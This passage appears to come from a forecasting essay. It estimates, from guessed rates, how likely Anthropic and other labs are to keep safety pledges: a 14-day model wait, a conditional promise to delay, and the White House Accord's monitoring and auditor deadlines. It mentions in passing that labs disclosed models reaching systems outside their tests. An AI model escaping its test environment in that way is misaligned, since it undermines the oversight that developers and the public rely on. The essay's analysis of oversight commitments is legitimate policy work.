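That ratio could worsen quickly near the end of the race. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Afterimage, did not expect Amodei to cheat on safety unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, because cheating earlier would lose trust for very little gain. Shortly before superintelligence, each new model might speed up research by far more than 20%, and future trust would be worth much less.

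The same arithmetic may help explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei recommends 60 to 90. With a 20% speed-up, a 60-day wait loses ten days of progress per model. If C stayed at seven days, the chance of giving way would be about 50% each time, and the rule would be unlikely to last a year. A law would change this by raising C and making rivals wait too. The Straits Times gives a similar explanation, attributing the shorter period to pressure from competition and investors.

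### Delaying when Anthropic has a clear lead

Anthropic promises to delay a model under certain conditions, but warns that it often "will not have enough information" to tell whether those conditions hold. The chance that the promise's wording lasts therefore needs a separate estimate from the chance that the promise ever delays a model.

This commitment is aimed mainly at other developers. Anthropic says such commitments may help avoid a race to the bottom if rivals also take safety seriously and can demonstrate it. Few other people have much reason to rely on a promise with so many conditions, so weakening it would probably cause less anger than dropping the old pause pledge did.

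The wording has been in place since February 2026, but in July Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold that makes a model highly capable. One such change in just over nine months suggests a monthly rate of about 10%. A single event is weak evidence, and the longer record suggests 4%, so take 6% (guess). The chance that Anthropic does not weaken the promise in 12 months is then

0.94¹² ≈ 48%

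with a range from 28% at 10% a month to 61% at 4%. This leaves out lapses at a trigger, which hardly affect the total because the trigger is so unlikely to arrive.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that within the year Anthropic concludes that an actual model, not just an expected one, has crossed the automated-research threshold (guess). It must also find clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. Since Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, he would need an unusual reason to believe this. A 5% chance seems generous enough (guess), which makes the chance that the trigger arrives

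0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

Anthropic's Risk Reports may help readers judge whether its promise to delay will apply soon. If the company defends going ahead by pointing to similar risks from rivals' models, it will have difficulty claiming that those rivals are far behind, so the promise probably won't apply soon.

Suppose the trigger does arrive, with a three-month lead (guess). Anthropic would have to be ready to spend the whole lead on safety. If it values the extra safety at half the lead (guess), the mean temptation is about 45 days. Openly breaking a written "will" might harm it as much as losing another 45 days (guess), so b is exp(−1), or 37%, and the chance that it delays is 63%. The obligation ends when a rival catches up, so this estimate needs no separate correction for rivals.

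If the trigger arrives halfway through the year on average, the promise has to last about six months first:

| What has to happen | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise lasts six months | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Anthropic concludes that it has a highly capable model (guess) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It finds clear evidence that no rival soon will (guess) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| It delays instead of changing or breaking the rule (guess) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
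| All four | 0.2% | 1.7% | 11% |

For the last step, using the low figure halves C and using the high figure doubles it. The evidence about rivals affects the result most, and changing that input alone moves the result from about 0.3% to 7%.

Anthropic makes both judgements, so the last two steps are connected. A company that didn't want to delay would find it easier to call the evidence unclear than to break its promise. So if Anthropic did announce that it had a clear lead, it would probably intend to delay, and 63% may be too low. But the same reasoning makes the announcement less likely.

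This promise is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic will slow down in 2027. The November delay happened without it, and Amodei has said he would delay again if he weren't satisfied. The company's own view of its security in January will probably matter more than Appendix A.

### Outside auditors by December 31

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Later lists of signatories include SpaceX, which owns xAI. The signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of protection. Developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal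 team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Deadline | What each company undertook | How a miss would show |
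|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hard to see, since a company can rename an existing team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easy to see if the company won't name one |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Immediately, because the roadmap has to be public |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Hard to see unless the company publishes them |
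| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Not a breach, because the company only has to aim for it |

The White House's own statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses the weaker wording for the board meeting. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could sign a contract on December 30 and keep its promise for the moment.

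The most important audience is the administration. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms suggest that C is low.

But the people asking for compliance can put pressure on a company in other ways. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so breaking a public promise might have legal consequences. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force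 starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that missed the date while five others met it would also stand out.

The companies have little temptation to break this pledge. They have to pay an auditor and give it some access, but they don't have to hold back a model. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so it may have little left to do. The shared deadline reduces the temptation further, because complying puts none of the six companies at much of a disadvantage.

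The time remaining hardly matters either, because the deadline was only 25 days away on December 6. Even at 16% a month, the highest rate calculated from any of the revisions Zhu traced, a promise would have about an 87% chance of lasting that long. At 4% a month, it would have a 97% chance.

If C is three times the mean temptation (guess), each company has a 5% chance of missing the deadline. For all six, the answer depends on whether they would fail for separate reasons or together:

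- If the companies decide independently, all six comply with a chance of 0.95⁶, or 74%.
- If they all comply or all fail, for instance because the White House postpones the date, the chance is 95%.

The truth is probably nearer the higher figure, since the companies face the same officials and can see what the others do.

Keeping the arrangement for the following 12 months is harder. Once a company has announced its auditor, it could limit the auditor's access or let the contract end. At 1% a month (guess), one company's chance of complying on time and keeping both its team and its auditor for a year is

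0.95 × 0.99¹² ≈ 84%

The chance is 66% if the monthly rate is 3% and 89% if it is 0.5%. The monthly rate affects the estimate for a single company most. By comparison, raising the chance of missing the deadline from 2% to 10% lowers the estimate only from 87% to 80%. For all six companies, the chance is 36% if they decide independently and 84% if they move together. Much of C comes from the administration's attention, so a president who lost interest could lower C for every signatory at once.

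A company can also keep its auditor without receiving a completed audit. If we guess that a company that keeps its auditor has a 50% chance of receiving a completed audit within the year, the chance that its promise produces one is only about 42%. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, and a law that set a deadline for the auditor's report would raise that chance more than another promise to hire an auditor.

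### What would show these estimates to be wrong

One outcome can't prove a 52% forecast wrong, but some outcomes would show that a guess behind it was badly off. For the 14-day wait, the clearest such outcome would be Anthropic using its next frontier-advancing model for capabilities research within 14 days, or scrapping the wait to do so, while it was level with its rivals or ahead. Under the estimate, this has only a 5% chance, so if it happened, the guess about C would almost certainly be too high.

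The estimate for the promise to delay would be wrong in the other direction if Anthropic announced during 2027 that it had clear evidence of a lead and held back a model for that reason. A Risk Report that described every rival as far behind would be an early sign of this.

The Accord will be tested first. If any of the six companies still has no external auditor on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline, and the administration does nothing, then breaking the promise carries much smaller consequences than estimated.
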